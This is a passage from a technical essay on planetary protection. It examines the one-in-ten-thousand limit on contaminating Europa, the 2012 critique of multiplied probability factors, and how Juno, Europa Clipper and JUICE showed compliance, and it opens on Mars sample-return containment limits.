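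The majority recommended that every mission keep the chance of contaminating Europa's ocean with a viable Earth organism below one in ten thousand. They based the number on COSPAR's precedents, citing the 1964 resolution, whose reasons for choosing it were already unclear. Because they applied the limit to organisms reaching the ocean rather than to those aboard the spacecraft, engineers could count sterilization by Jupiter's radiation toward meeting it.

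The limit covered contamination "at any time in the future". Europa's surface is roughly 10 to 100 million years old, and the National Academies' *Executive Summary* warns that over such a period, surface debris is likely to end up in the deep ice or the ocean. Because the limit had no end date, the microbes had to die before they got there, however long the journey took.

### Four classes of microbe and seven factors

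The National Academies' *Calculating the Probability of Contamination, Pc*, an appendix to the task group's report, works through an example in which an orbiter circles Europa for several weeks and then crashes. The group sorted the microbes aboard by their resistance to radiation.

| Class | Microbes | Number aboard that would grow in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary microbes of all kinds | 150 million |
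| B | Heat-resistant spores | 3 million |
| C | Spores that also resist radiation | 3,000 |
| D | Highly radiation-resistant microbes that do not form spores | 150,000 |

The group started with the limit of 300,000 surface spores for a Mars lander and multiplied it by ten to include spores sealed inside the hardware, since ocean water might eventually corrode everything and release them. Samples from Viking had contained between 3 and 60 culturable microbes for each spore, so the group assumed 50. It had no data on radiation resistance and arbitrarily set class C at 0.1 percent of class B, and class D at 0.1 percent of class A.

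For each class, the group multiplied the number aboard by seven factors.

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Live cells for each one that grows in a laboratory | 1,000 |
| F2 | Fraction that survives sterilization before launch | 1 (no treatment) |
| F3 | Fraction that survives the cruise to Jupiter | 0.1 for A, 1 for B and C, 0.5 for D |
| F4 | Fraction that survives a radiation dose of 7 megarads (Mrad) | 10^(−5) for D, 10^(−10) for the others |
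| F5 | Chance of landing at a geologically active site | 0.1 |
| F6 | Fraction of the spacecraft under at least a metre of ice | 0.5 |
| F7 | Probability of growth in the ocean | 10^(−6) |

Seven megarads is an enormous dose. About a tenth of a megarad kills 99.9 percent of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Class D is the exception, and its best-known member, *Deinococcus radiodurans*, is especially tough when frozen. For class D the calculation is

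150,000 × 1,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 10^(−5) × 0.1 × 0.5 × 10^(−6) = 3.75 × 10^(−5)

The other classes add almost nothing: 7.5 × 10^(−8) for A, 1.5 × 10^(−8) for B and 1.5 × 10^(−11) for C. The total is 3.8 × 10^(−5), a little over a third of the limit. (The appendix prints class A's radiation survival as 10^(−1), but its result for that class requires 10^(−10).)

The mission only narrowly met the limit. If class D had made up 0.3 percent of ordinary microbes instead of 0.1 percent, the total would have been 1.1 in 10,000, which is over the limit. The radiation dose affected the result even more.

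| Dose to every part of the spacecraft | Fraction of class D that survives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Mrad | 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 in 1,000 |
| 7 Mrad | 1 in 100,000 | 3.8 in 100,000 |
| 8 Mrad | 1 in 100 million | 1.3 in 10 million |

An orbiter that crashed early, or had one well-shielded box, could therefore exceed the limit by a factor of nearly 40. But some of the inputs were very cautious. Models of Europa's surface gave about a one-in-1,000 chance that a given spot would be active within 7,000 years, the time a microbe a metre down would take to receive a lethal dose. The group used one in ten because highly active terrain might cover a tenth of the moon.

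The group called the growth factor, F7, a guess. It was the product of a 0.2 chance of surviving the conditions on the way, a 0.5 chance that the ocean has the right nutrients, a 0.001 chance that a microbe can use the available chemical energy, and a 0.01 chance that it can grow there. Including F7 makes the calculation about organisms that grow, but the recommended limit covers any viable organism in the ocean, whether or not it multiplies. Without F7, the formula gives an expected 37.5 live class D organisms reaching the ocean. They would share one landing site, so the chance that any arrive is close to the 10 percent chance of hitting an active site. The example meets the limit by a factor of almost three if contamination requires growth, but exceeds it by a factor of about 1,000 if arrival is enough.

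The task group also considered simpler ways to comply. It ruled out showing that a spacecraft carried no class C or D microbes, because most microbes cannot be grown and counted. A team could also show that the spacecraft had less than a one-in-10,000 chance of ever hitting Europa, but the group doubted that this was possible for an orbiter, because its path near the moon is chaotic. Slides posted by COSPAR (2023) show that this approach has worked for JUICE, which only flies past Europa.

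### Overlapping reductions and unknown values

A second National Research Council committee reviewed this work in 2012 and rejected the calculation. It objected that the factors were not independent and that almost none had a reliable value.

Its main example was survival during the cruise and in Jupiter's radiation. The formula multiplies the two survival fractions as if different microbes died at each stage, but many that die during the cruise would have died at Jupiter anyway. The biology supports this objection. According to the National Research Council's *Microbial Metabolism and Physiology* (2012), microbes that resist both radiation and drying seem to rely on a single system that protects their proteins, which then repair the DNA.

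Suppose a spacecraft carries a million microbes. In tests on fresh samples, 1 percent survive a vacuum and 1 percent survive a dose of radiation, so multiplication predicts 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 100 survivors of both. Now suppose that some of the survivors in each test are tough cells that can withstand both stresses, while the rest survive by chance, independently of the other test.

| Share of each test's survivors that are tough | Microbes that survive both |
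|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 10 percent | about 1,080 |
| 50 percent | about 5,030 |
| All | 10,000 |

Even a slight overlap makes the formula's answer ten times too low. This kind of dependence is an exception, since dependence between microbes on the same planet usually makes the answer too high.

For the Europa example, however, the correction is small. Class D accounts for most of the risk, and half of its members survive the cruise. If every cell that can survive the radiation can also survive the cruise, the factor of 0.5 no longer applies and the total doubles to 7.6 in 100,000, which is still within the limit. Overlap with the growth factor matters more. If the same cells can also withstand Europa's cold, salt and pressure, the growth factor of 0.2 no longer applies either, and the total rises to 3.8 in 10,000.

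Survival chances can still be multiplied when resistance to vacuum and radiation overlaps. The chance of surviving both stresses is the chance of surviving the vacuum times the chance that *a survivor of the vacuum* also survives the radiation. In the last row of the table, the second chance is 1 rather than 0.01, which gives the correct product. Harrison and North had recommended such conditional estimates in 1973. The task group made one when it defined its last growth factor as a share of the organisms already suited to the other conditions. To apply the method throughout, laboratories would have to irradiate microbes that had already been exposed to a vacuum. NASA's Europa Clipper team took this general approach, and the *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) describes the team's model as interdependent.

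The committee's objection to the values is harder to answer. It thought that nobody could estimate any factor to within orders of magnitude of its true value, except perhaps the chance of landing at an active site. It also pointed out that the total is at least as uncertain as the least certain factor. If the number of microbes aboard could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 either way, the example's total could be anything from 3.8 in 100 million to 3.8 in 100.

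When a parameter is this uncertain, a calculation of the overall probability should use its average value rather than a best guess. Suppose that experts consider growth probabilities of 10^(−4), 10^(−6) and 10^(−8) equally likely. The task group used the middle value, but the average is 3.4 × 10^(−5), which is 34 times higher. Using the average raises the example's total to about 1.3 in 1,000, well over the limit. The task group did not try to account for uncertainty in its parameters.

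The committee concluded that agencies should not multiply such estimates unless data "unequivocally define the values, statistical variation, and mutual independence" of every factor. Almost no risk model in any field would meet this standard. The factors also don't mathematically need to be independent, but it is reasonable to require known values when the result must be compared with a limit as precise as one in ten thousand.

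### Seven yes-or-no questions

In place of the formula, the committee proposed seven questions. The National Academies list them in full, and each begins "Do current data indicate".

| Question | A "yes" means that |
|---|---|
| 1. Liquid water | The destination has none |
| 2. Key elements | At least one element that life needs is missing |
| 3. Physical conditions | They are outside the known limits of Earth life |
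| 4. Chemical energy | No accessible source exists |
| 5. Contact | The spacecraft has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of touching a habitable place within 1,000 years |
| 6. Complex nutrients | Too few exist for damaged microbes to recover |
| 7. Mild heating | Five hours at 60 °C would kill every kind of microbe that could grow there |

If any answer is "yes", the mission needs no further measures beyond routine cleaning and, for question 7, the mild heating itself. If no answer is "yes", the whole spacecraft needs heat sterilization like Viking's. *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* (Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues, 2019) misstates this rule as requiring sterilization after a single "no".

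The questions avoid multiplying guesses, but the word "indicate" still implies an unstated probability. *Hierarchical Decisions for Planetary Protection* (National Research Council, 2012) explains that the word means the preponderance of data supports the answer. In a civil court, a preponderance of evidence means more likely than not. On that reading, experts who saw a 40 percent chance of liquid water could answer "yes" to question 1 and release the mission. To be as strict as question 5, they would have to be 99.99 percent sure there was no water.

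The committee probably intended something much closer to certainty. Elsewhere it asked planners to "confidently demonstrate" that an element was too scarce, and asked for new data to show "unequivocally" that there was no chemical energy. The National Research Council's *Event Sequence Diagram for the Determination of Planetary Protection Measures* (2012), which redraws the questions as a diagram for engineers, treats a world as potentially habitable when the information is undetermined. These defaults are sensible, but they set different standards of proof, none of them numerical.

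Errors can also compound across the questions, which the committee had hoped to avoid. Because one "yes" is enough to release a mission, each question adds a chance of releasing it wrongly. If experts had a 5 percent chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each of the first four questions about a habitable moon, and their errors were independent, they would release the mission 19 percent of the time.

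In practice, the first four questions mostly rule out small bodies that have always been frozen. The National Research Council's *A Geophysical Perspective and Inventory of Habitable Environments on Icy Bodies* (2012) assumes that the chemistry of moons with oceans might support life, and admits that it includes the question about elements mainly for "intellectual completeness". The decision therefore usually depends on question 5, which explicitly sets the same probability limit as before.

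This probability is easier to defend than the old total because it depends on the spacecraft's path and the moon's geology and requires no count of microbes, but estimating it still involves uncertainty. For a Europa lander, the task group's one-in-ten chance of an active site would fail the test by a factor of 1,000. The surface models' figure of one in 1,000 over 7,000 years is equivalent to about 1.4 in 10,000 over 1,000 years, which only just fails. Anything buried would still have to reach the ocean, so the true chance of contact is lower and the lander might even pass.

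Questions 6 and 7 concern biology, and the evidence for them was incomplete. In one experiment, the dose that left a tenth of *D. radiodurans* cells alive was 1.2 Mrad if they recovered in a rich broth, but 0.5 Mrad if they first spent several hours in a plain salt solution. An ocean poor in organic matter might therefore kill damaged microbes, but no one has sampled Europa's ocean. The committee also called for research into how much heating kills the spores of cold-loving bacteria, which is the subject of question 7. The National Research Council's *Necessary Research* (2012) reports that the answers to several of the questions remained uncertain.

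### An arbitrary limit that stayed

The same committee called the limit of one in ten thousand arbitrary but kept it. The National Research Council's *Current Status of Planetary Protection Policies for Icy Bodies* (2012) cites caution, the record of earlier missions, and the practical concern that a new number would have distracted from the problems with the formula, which the committee considered more serious.

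It also defended using a Mars limit for Europa, arguing that roughly the same standard should apply to both worlds because scientists ranked studying them almost equally. This assumes that an accident would do similar damage in each place. Rettberg and colleagues expect contamination to be mostly local on Mars, but it could become global in an ocean, which is a reason for a stricter limit on Europa.

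The committee checked its limit of one in ten thousand per mission by multiplying it by a hundred missions over 1,000 years, which should give a total of less than one. Any limit stricter than one in a hundred would also have passed, so the check can't show that one in ten thousand is the right choice. Keeping the total within COSPAR's default of one in a thousand would require a limit of about one in 100,000 per mission.

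A non-arbitrary alternative was to require a spacecraft to be less likely to contaminate a moon than meteorites from Earth are over the period in which missions fly. Asteroid impacts can blast rocks off the Earth, and some of these may carry live microbes to other worlds. Contamination that was likely to happen naturally anyway would do little harm to science. The committee dropped the idea because natural delivery to the outer solar system is presumably very rare, so the limit might have ruled out exploring the icy moons at all. The committee was in effect choosing a limit that missions could meet, which is a legitimate consideration but does not help determine how much contamination risk is acceptable.

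### Juno's extra factor

COSPAR had formally adopted the one-in-10,000 limit for icy bodies in March 2011, along with a shorter list of factors to multiply. The 2012 committee thought this version had the same faults as the original. It was also open-ended, because a project could add its own factors. The project for Juno, a NASA spacecraft launched to Jupiter in August 2011, had already done so.

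Juno might have hit Europa, although Europa was not its destination. Kowalkowski, Lam and Johannesen (2008), in *Planetary Protection Trajectory Analysis for the Juno Mission*, explained that the spacecraft's long, narrow orbit would gradually turn. The point where it crossed the plane of Jupiter's large moons would move inward from beyond Callisto, the outermost, and across the moons' paths. The plan was to steer Juno into Jupiter at the end of the mission, but if it failed early, it would be left in orbit.

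*Europa planetary protection for Juno Jupiter Orbiter (2013)* lists the analyses behind the project's case. Engineers estimated how many microbes were aboard, how many radiation would kill, how likely the final manoeuvre was to succeed, and what paths the spacecraft might take if it failed. They also estimated how many microbes would die in a collision with an icy moon. According to the 2012 committee, Juno met the limit only after the project added this last estimate, which came from computer simulations of a high-speed impact.

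An impact at such speeds heats and shatters a spacecraft, so leaving out this effect would have overstated the risk. The way it entered the calculation is still a concern, because any survival fraction below 1 lowers the total. A team over the limit therefore has a reason to look for more such fractions, and once it meets the limit, it has no reason to look for anything that would raise the total. The new factor may also overlap with the old ones if the cells that best survive radiation are also the hardest to kill with heat. COSPAR has since added survival of landing or impact to its standard list, so later projects at least have to address it from the start.

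### The −28 °C boundary

COSPAR did not adopt the seven questions to replace the calculation. Its panel reviewed the rules for icy worlds, and Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024) published the proposals that the 2026 policy is based on. The policy now covers every roughly round body with an outer layer of mostly water ice, including Pluto and the large asteroid Ceres. It applies the same requirements to all of them as to Europa, unless a mission team can justify less strict ones.

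The limit is still one in ten thousand over 1,000 years, but it now applies to the chance of a microbe reaching any place warmer than −28 °C, rather than liquid water as in earlier rules. COSPAR already used this temperature limit for special regions on Mars. COSPAR argues that liquid water was a misleading test because some brines stay liquid below −40 °C but are far too salty for life. The 2012 committee had noted that mixtures of water and ammonia might stay liquid down to −97 °C.

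The new boundary removes pockets of very cold brine from the calculation and adds solid ice at −20 °C. Ice gets warmer with depth, so the boundary lies above the ocean. If the temperature rose evenly from −170 °C at the surface of a 20 km shell to 0 °C at its base, the ice would reach −28 °C at a depth of about 16.7 km, and debris would have 3.3 km less to travel than under the old rule. Where warm ice is slowly churning within the shell, the boundary could be only several kilometres down. The change therefore makes the rule somewhat stricter for worlds with warm ice above an ocean.

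A mission team now calculates in two stages. It first estimates the chance that any part of the spacecraft will reach a place above −28 °C within 1,000 years, using the chance of impact, worst-case crash conditions and the speed of transport through the ice. If the result is below one in ten thousand, the mission moves to the less strict Category II. This test is very close to the 2012 committee's question 5. Only a mission that fails the test goes on to the second stage, where the team estimates the number of microbes aboard and their survival through the cruise, the radiation and the impact.

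The time limit matters a great deal in the first stage. For Ganymede, JUICE's main target, one study found that debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice that warm. That is enough to meet a 1,000-year limit, but it would not have met the limit the task group set in 2000, which had no end date.

The policy is still ambiguous about the second stage. It limits the probability of introducing a viable organism into a warm enough place, but its list of factors includes "survival and proliferation" after arrival. A team that multiplies by a small probability of growth is therefore calculating the probability of a different event from the one the policy limits. In the task group's example, including growth lowered the result by a factor of more than 1,000.

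ESA asked the European Science Foundation to review the proposals. In *Review of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Update for Icy Worlds Exploration*, Tobie, Bouquet and colleagues (2025) supported keeping the −28 °C threshold for replication but warned that some microbes may remain active below it. They also reported that, in newer models of ice fractures, contamination can reach an ocean in less than 1,000 years in places such as Europa's broken "chaos" terrain and the long cracks near the south pole of Saturn's moon Enceladus.

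COSPAR accepts that it would be very difficult for a mission to either moon to pass the first stage, because both may have water near the surface. Teams planning these missions will probably still have to multiply a microbe count by a series of survival fractions, a method the 2012 committee advised against.

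## Europa Clipper: meeting the limit by modelling impacts

Europa Clipper, which NASA launched in October 2024, met the limit of one in ten thousand while relying very little on its microbes dying. The spacecraft is due to enter orbit around Jupiter in April 2030 and fly past Europa 49 times, often at an altitude of only about 25 km. No part of it is meant to land, so it can contaminate Europa only by crashing. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used probabilistic risk assessment, a method the nuclear industry pioneered, to estimate the chance of a crash and what would happen to the wreckage.

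### From a failure in orbit to a live microbe in the water

For Clipper to contaminate Europa, it would have to lose control and hit the moon. Geological activity would then have to renew the surface under some of the wreckage before the year 3000, while at least one microbe there was still alive. DiNicola gives the model as a sum over the spacecraft's manoeuvres:

Pc = sum of P(I) × P(R | I) × P(S | I and R)

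Here I is an impact caused by a failure after a particular manoeuvre, R is renewal of the surface, S is the survival of at least one microbe, and the bar means "given".

Each manoeuvre puts Clipper on a path it would keep following if it lost control. *An approach to estimate the total probability of impact* (Arrieta, Buffington and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project simulates those uncontrolled flights. For each manoeuvre, the project runs many simulations with slightly different starting conditions, reflecting errors in the engine burn and in the known positions of the moons. Each simulation records whether the spacecraft hits a moon, falls into Jupiter, escapes or is still flying at the end. Engineers combine these results with the chance of a failure at that point in the mission.

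Radiation is one likely cause of failure. *Probabilistic Assessment of the Failure Risk of the Europa Clipper Spacecraft* (Ding, Duggan and colleagues, 2020) presents a separate, illustrative model of radiation-induced failure over 45 orbits, with radiation, shielding and component tolerance all varying randomly.

In a crash at a shallow angle, fragments would skip across the ice. The team divided Europa's surface into squares one kilometre wide and estimated how many would receive a fragment carrying microbes. It assumed hard ice without pores, which breaks up the spacecraft more and scatters the pieces further.

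The survival estimate treats each region of the spacecraft separately because shielding differs so much between them. Exposed booms receive a very high dose of radiation, while the titanium vault that protects the electronics also protects any microbes inside. The crash would also kill some of the microbes. Simulations in *Europa Clipper Impact*, by Garcia, Quintana and colleagues, showed substantial heating in all parts of the spacecraft, mainly from its components smashing into each other.

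The team's results at the mission's critical design review in December 2020 were:

| Event | Best case | Middle estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on Europa | 0.42% | 1.25% | 2.43% |
| Renewal of a contaminated square before 3000, given an impact | 0.0066% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| At least one live microbe, given both | 70% | 68% | 98% |
| Contamination | 1.9 in 10 million | 2.3 in 100,000 | 8.2 in 10,000 |

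The middle estimate is a little under a quarter of the limit. Most of the reduction comes from the slow renewal of the ice, and microbial death contributes only a factor of about 1.5. If every microbe survived, the middle estimate would rise to 3.3 in 100,000 and still be within the limit. Compliance therefore doesn't depend on the poorly known survival fractions that dominated the calculation made in 2000.

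### Why sterilization alone would not have worked

The team also calculated that if the mission counted only sterilization before launch toward reducing the risk, it would need a 13-log reduction, which leaves one microbe in ten trillion.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With a 1.25 percent chance of impact, the chance that any microbe survives would have to be below 0.0001 ÷ 0.0125 = 0.008. JPL's *Biological Cleanliness* gives an estimate of fewer than 350,000 spores aboard at launch. The project originally assumed 60,000 live organisms for each spore, which gives at most 21 billion organisms. Reducing 21 billion organisms to an average of 0.008 survivors takes a 12.4-log reduction. The planning estimates assumed dirtier hardware than the final count indicated, which may explain the rest of the difference.

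Smaller reductions would achieve very little. A three-log treatment would still leave 21 million organisms, and under the limit, a single live organism in the water counts as contamination. The chance that at least one organism survives stays close to 1 until the expected number of survivors falls to around one. According to *Protecting ocean worlds*, the reduction had to exceed 11 logs before it affected the total.

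At Viking's rate of 7.5 hours per log, 13 logs would take about four days of heating. NASA now bases its heating credits on a bacterium that takes 20 to 50 times as long to kill as the previous standard, so the required treatment could last months. Most spacecraft electronics and optics could not withstand it. Even a treatment they survived might make them less reliable, which would make the spacecraft more likely to crash into Europa. The older formula treated sterilization and the chance of impact as separate factors, so it could not show this trade-off.

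The project therefore relied on the low chance of an impact followed by renewal of the surface, rather than trying to show that the wreckage would be sterile. It still limited spores to 300 per square metre on most hardware. The limit was 1,000 per square metre on parts that could not be cleaned and that heat would make unreliable, and on parts that radiation or the heat of a crash would sterilize. These limits came from earlier Mars spacecraft and launch vehicles, not from the risk model.

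### Estimating how fast Europa renews its surface

Because nobody has seen Europa's surface change, the team inferred the rate of renewal from the surface's age, which planetary scientists estimate by counting craters. Europa has few craters, which implies an average surface age of 40 to 90 million years. Uncertainty about how often comets and asteroids hit Europa, and gaps in the photographs, widen the range to 20–200 million years.

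If geological activity renews one twenty-millionth of the surface each year, the average age eventually settles at 20 million years. The team reversed this reasoning and used the reciprocal of the average age as the annual chance that any one square is renewed. For A contaminated squares, t years and an average age a, the chance that at least one square is renewed is

P = 1 − e^(−A × t / a)

With 1,000 contaminated squares, 1,000 years and an average age of 65 million years, the chance is 1.5 percent.

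The formula treats renewal as a random process with a constant rate and no memory. It also treats the squares as independent, although most of Europa's geological features are much larger than a square kilometre. The team chose that size because a crack must cut through a cold, brittle layer at least about a kilometre thick to let material move downwards. The team's comparison for the same 1,000 squares shows that larger areas of renewal give a much lower risk.

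| Area renewed at one time | Features of about this size | Chance within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | The model's assumption | 1.5% |
| 10 km² | The smallest ridges | 0.15% |
| 100 km² | The smallest large impact features | 0.015% |
| 1,000 km² or more | Chaos terrain, bands | 0.0015% |

The expected number of contaminated squares renewed is about 0.015 in every row. But in the last row, a single event renews all 1,000 squares together, so the chance that any are renewed is a thousand times lower. Harrison and North described the same effect of dependence for microbes on Mars.

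The team also assumed that microbes reach water as soon as renewal begins, although real transport can be far slower. Meltwater beneath a ridge may take 1,000 to 100,000 years to drain to the ocean, and some bands form over 100,000 years or more. Because the model already treats any renewal as contamination, COSPAR's later change of criterion from liquid water to ice warmer than −28 °C would probably have made little difference to the result.

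The model gives every part of Europa the same chance of renewal, which could make the estimate too low. This assumption is reasonable if the wreckage could land anywhere. But if the likely crash sites lie mostly in active terrain, such as the chaos regions where Tobie and colleagues reported fast transport to the ocean, the average renewal rate is too low for those sites.

### Settling the inputs in 2018

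In November 2018, NASA and JPL held a three-day workshop with outside microbiologists, Europa geologists, statisticians and impact specialists. The model's first estimate was 1.5 in 10,000, which did not meet the requirement. Changing the trajectory would have reduced the risk of impact but required drastic changes to the mission's science.

*Protecting ocean worlds* lists the inputs that participants agreed to revise, including these:

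| Input | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Squares contaminated by one fragment | 4 | 1 |
| Angle below which debris skips across the ice | 30° | Below 15° |
| Radiation dose treated as sterilizing | 10 Mrad | 2.5 Mrad |
| Live organisms for each spore | 60,000 | 1,200 |
| Period of biological exploration | 100 years | 1,000 years, ending in 3000 |

The first three changes were enough to bring the estimate below the limit. They seem unlikely to have done so if the period had also become ten times longer, so the first estimate probably already used 1,000 years.

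The radiation value of 2.5 Mrad has weak support. JPL engineers had reviewed 130 survival curves for 70 species and found that most ordinary cells died between 1 and 3 Mrad, but they could not extrapolate reliably for the toughest organisms, such as *D. radiodurans*. The value is common in medical sterilization, and JUICE's planners had also used it. In the 2000 calculation, one in a thousand of the most resistant cells survived 6 Mrad. This disagreement would greatly change the older formula's result, but here it can affect only the survival term, which is already close to 1.

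The workshop also examined how engineers record a swab on which nothing grows. Some earlier projects had counted each zero as one spore to be cautious. A swab covers at most 25 square centimetres, so this rule gives at least 400 spores per square metre even if every swab is clean. *Protecting ocean worlds* gives Clipper's total surface as about 7,500 square metres, so the rule would add about three million spores to its count. When JPL retested 373 swabs from the Perseverance rover by other culture methods, more than 99 percent of the zeros were genuine. Participants agreed to replace the rule with a statistical estimate.

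Changing inputs after a failed result raises the same suspicion as Juno's extra factor. The review by outside experts was a real safeguard, although they knew which answer the mission needed. For example, JPL wanted to use lower estimates of recontamination because recent spacecraft had been much cleaner than the official values implied, but the experts insisted on the official values until researchers had produced new ones and had them reviewed. NASA headquarters and JPL then signed a memorandum fixing the model and its inputs, so the project could not later change them on its own.

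### Surface age, the cutoff and the remaining judgments

The model fixes several faults in the older formula. It gives each simulated failure its own date, path, impact speed and angle, so it can link a late failure to a higher radiation dose and less time before the year 3000. The 2012 committee had objected to multiplying factors that were not independent, and the model instead makes survival conditional on the earlier events. It also calculates the chance of at least one survivor instead of the expected number of survivors.

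The total still depends on the surface age and the cutoff. The table scales the middle estimate, which appears to use an average surface age of 65 million years, and keeps every other input fixed. Values above 1 exceed the limit.

| Average surface age | Multiple of the limit, 1,000 years | Multiple of the limit, 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million years | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 65 million years | 0.23 | 2.2 |
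| 20 million years | 0.73 | about 7 |
| 10 million years | 1.5 | about 13 |

With the 1,000-year cutoff, the mission meets the limit at any average age above about 15 million years. That includes the whole range the team considered, but not the 10 million years that the task group used as its youngest age in 2000. At an average age of 65 million years, the mission would exceed the limit with any cutoff later than about 4,400 years.

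With no cutoff, renewal becomes certain. The total would then approach the 1.25 percent chance of impact multiplied by the chance of survival, or more than 80 times the limit if survival stayed at 68 percent. Survival would fall as radiation kept killing microbes near the surface, but the project would again need reliable survival fractions to show compliance. The open-ended protection that the task group wanted in 2000 would have required a very different argument. The cutoff is a policy choice that no measurement of Europa could improve, and DiNicola calls defining the period "imperative" for Clipper.

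The spread of the debris matters even more than the surface age. Between the best and worst cases, the chance of renewal after an impact rises by a factor of about 530. The range in surface age accounts for a factor of 10, and most of the remaining factor of about 50 must come from how widely the debris scatters. Three of the five most influential inputs describe how the spacecraft breaks up, and engineers cannot estimate them much better until they know the strength of Europa's ice.

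The model uses full distributions for flight paths but only selected values for the surface age and the debris. These inputs are supposed to be conservative, yet the worst case exceeds the limit by a factor of eight. Accounting for this uncertainty would mean averaging the cases, weighted by how likely each one is. If the true inputs had a 10 percent chance of matching the worst case and otherwise matched the middle estimate, the average would be just over the limit of one in ten thousand. Ten percent is probably too much weight for a case in which every input is unfavourable, and the middle estimate also includes pessimistic assumptions. NASA's acceptance was reasonable, but it depended on a judgment about how much pessimism was enough.

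### JUICE and the simpler proof

JUICE, which ESA launched in April 2023, has to meet the same limit for two Europa flybys, on 2 and 16 July 2032. Witasse, Sarri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* that the project relied entirely on the chance of hitting Europa, without counting slow geology or the death of microbes in its favour, to avoid lengthy analyses.

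The team separated two kinds of accident. The spacecraft might enter its protective safe mode shortly before a flyby and then hit Europa, or it might fail completely at some other time and drift into Europa years later. For the longer-term risk, the team simulated uncontrolled flight for 1,000 years. In *JUICE planetary protection analysis*, Hermosin, Martín and colleagues (2019) divided the Jupiter tour into 123 arcs and ran repeated random simulations, because the moons' gravity makes long-term paths chaotic.

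Erd (2023), in *JUICE Mission Overview and Planetary Protection Approach*, puts the long-term probability at 7.4 in 100,000. The limit leaves 2.6 in 100,000 for accidents near the flybys, and Witasse and colleagues report that the two probabilities together are below the limit.

Clipper's middle estimate for the probability of an impact is about 170 times higher than JUICE's. Clipper makes 49 flybys and comes within about 25 km of the surface, while JUICE makes two and stays at least 400 km away. Dividing Clipper's impact risk evenly among its flybys gives about 2.6 in 10,000 per flyby, so a single flyby would exceed JUICE's allowance for its whole mission. A mission designed to study Europa closely could not use the simpler proof without giving up much of its science.

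JUICE's reported figure covers any collision with Europa, while Clipper's covers only a live microbe reaching water, so JUICE is not necessarily the riskier mission even though its figure is closer to the limit. If a JUICE crash had the same chance of leading to renewal as a Clipper crash in the middle estimate, JUICE's contamination risk would be about 2 in 10 million, even if every microbe survived.

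Some of JUICE's other figures depend on how many simulations were run. For the rocket's upper stage, Erd reports no simulated impacts on Mars and an upper bound of 9.6 in 100,000 at 99 percent confidence. With no hits in N runs, that bound is about 4.6/N, so the team must have run about 48,000 simulations. More runs without a hit would have lowered the bound for the same rocket. Simulated flights, unlike real landings, can be repeated often enough to test a limit of one in ten thousand, provided the model of the spacecraft's motion is right.

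### JPL's evidence to the National Academies in 2026

In 2026 DiNicola presented JPL's modelling to the National Academies' planetary protection committee. He reported that large reductions in Clipper's bioburden would not have lowered its risk significantly, and described similar work on a proposed Europa lander. The lander's designers had considered a system to incinerate it at the end of its mission. The model showed that the lander could meet the limit without one, and that much of the risk came from a rocket motor it would drop during descent.

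The debris model helps explain this. A lander that touches down intact contaminates perhaps one square kilometre, which has about a 1.5-in-100,000 chance of renewal by the year 3000. A crash can spread fragments over hundreds of square kilometres. In an illustrative calculation by the Clipper modellers, a lander with a 5 percent chance of crashing had a total risk of up to 5 in 10,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a crash.

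DiNicola also recalculated Viking's risk with the project's original method:

| Source of contamination | Chance for each Viking spacecraft |
|---|---|
| Orbiter hitting Mars | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| Cap of the lander's protective shell | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Material shed by the spacecraft | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| Sterilized lander | 0.1 in 100,000 |
| Total | 5.6 in 100,000 |

Viking met its limit of a one in ten thousand chance of contaminating Mars, and more than half of the remaining risk came from the orbiter. Without the final heat treatment, the lander alone would have had a 25 percent chance of contaminating Mars, according to the same method. Sterilization therefore looks essential for Viking but almost useless for Clipper.

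Much of that contrast comes from how the two methods treat growth. Viking's method gave each spore a separate one-in-a-million chance of growing, so killing 90 percent of the spores removed 90 percent of the risk. The Clipper model assumes that the water under Europa's ice is habitable and that a single live organism is enough to contaminate it. DiNicola was concerned that the Viking calculation contained hidden independence assumptions and that some of its probabilities were difficult to trace to a source.

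JPL is adapting the newer approach to Mars, where it will be harder to leave biology out of the model. The proposed model tracks microbes as they leave the hardware, travel to a habitable place and multiply there, so it again requires a probability of growth. It also requires models of wind-blown debris and of leaks from spacesuits and habitats. JPL planned to have a version for Viking running by the end of September 2026 and to develop the general Mars model in the following fiscal year. Isaacman issued his directive before work on the general model was due to begin.

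## Mars sample return: one in a million for a released particle

A mission that brings rock back from Mars has to protect Earth as well as Mars. The usual limit is a one-in-a-million chance that a single unsterilized Martian particle escapes, a hundred times smaller than Europa Clipper's limit on the chance of contaminating Europa's ocean with Earth microbes. The outbound spacecraft still has to meet the spore limits for a life-detection lander. COSPAR asks for this because a microbe from Earth in a sample tube could be mistaken for Martian life and keep all the samples in containment.

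### Containment without a number

The National Research Council's *Mars Sample Return* (1997) advised NASA to contain anything from Mars and treat it as hazardous until tests showed otherwise. It said NASA should also sterilize or leave behind any spacecraft surface exposed to Mars. If NASA could not verify containment on the way home, it should sterilize the sample in space or abandon it. The report attached no probability to this advice. It warned against relaxing the rules after a first sterile sample, because later missions would go to places where life was more likely.

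In 2009, a new committee reached much the same view in the National Academies' *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions*, judging the potential for large-scale harm to be low but "not demonstrably zero". It disagreed with its predecessor about verification. The National Research Council, in its summary of the study, called continuous monitoring of the seal "overly prescriptive". Earlier mission studies had had trouble working out how to do it, and the committee thought the money might be better spent on extra seals.

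The limit came from a letter that John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer, sent to JPL in June 1999. It contained draft requirements for a sample-return project that NASA was considering with France. Under these requirements, the chance of releasing an unsterilized particle at least 0.2 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) across had to stay below one in a million.

ESA asked for a review of this requirement in 2011, and the European Science Foundation's study, *Mars Sample Return backward contamination*, appeared in 2012. It kept the probability limit but reduced the particle size it applied to. Rummel, who had set the limit, co-wrote the study, so it benefited from his knowledge but was not fully independent of him.

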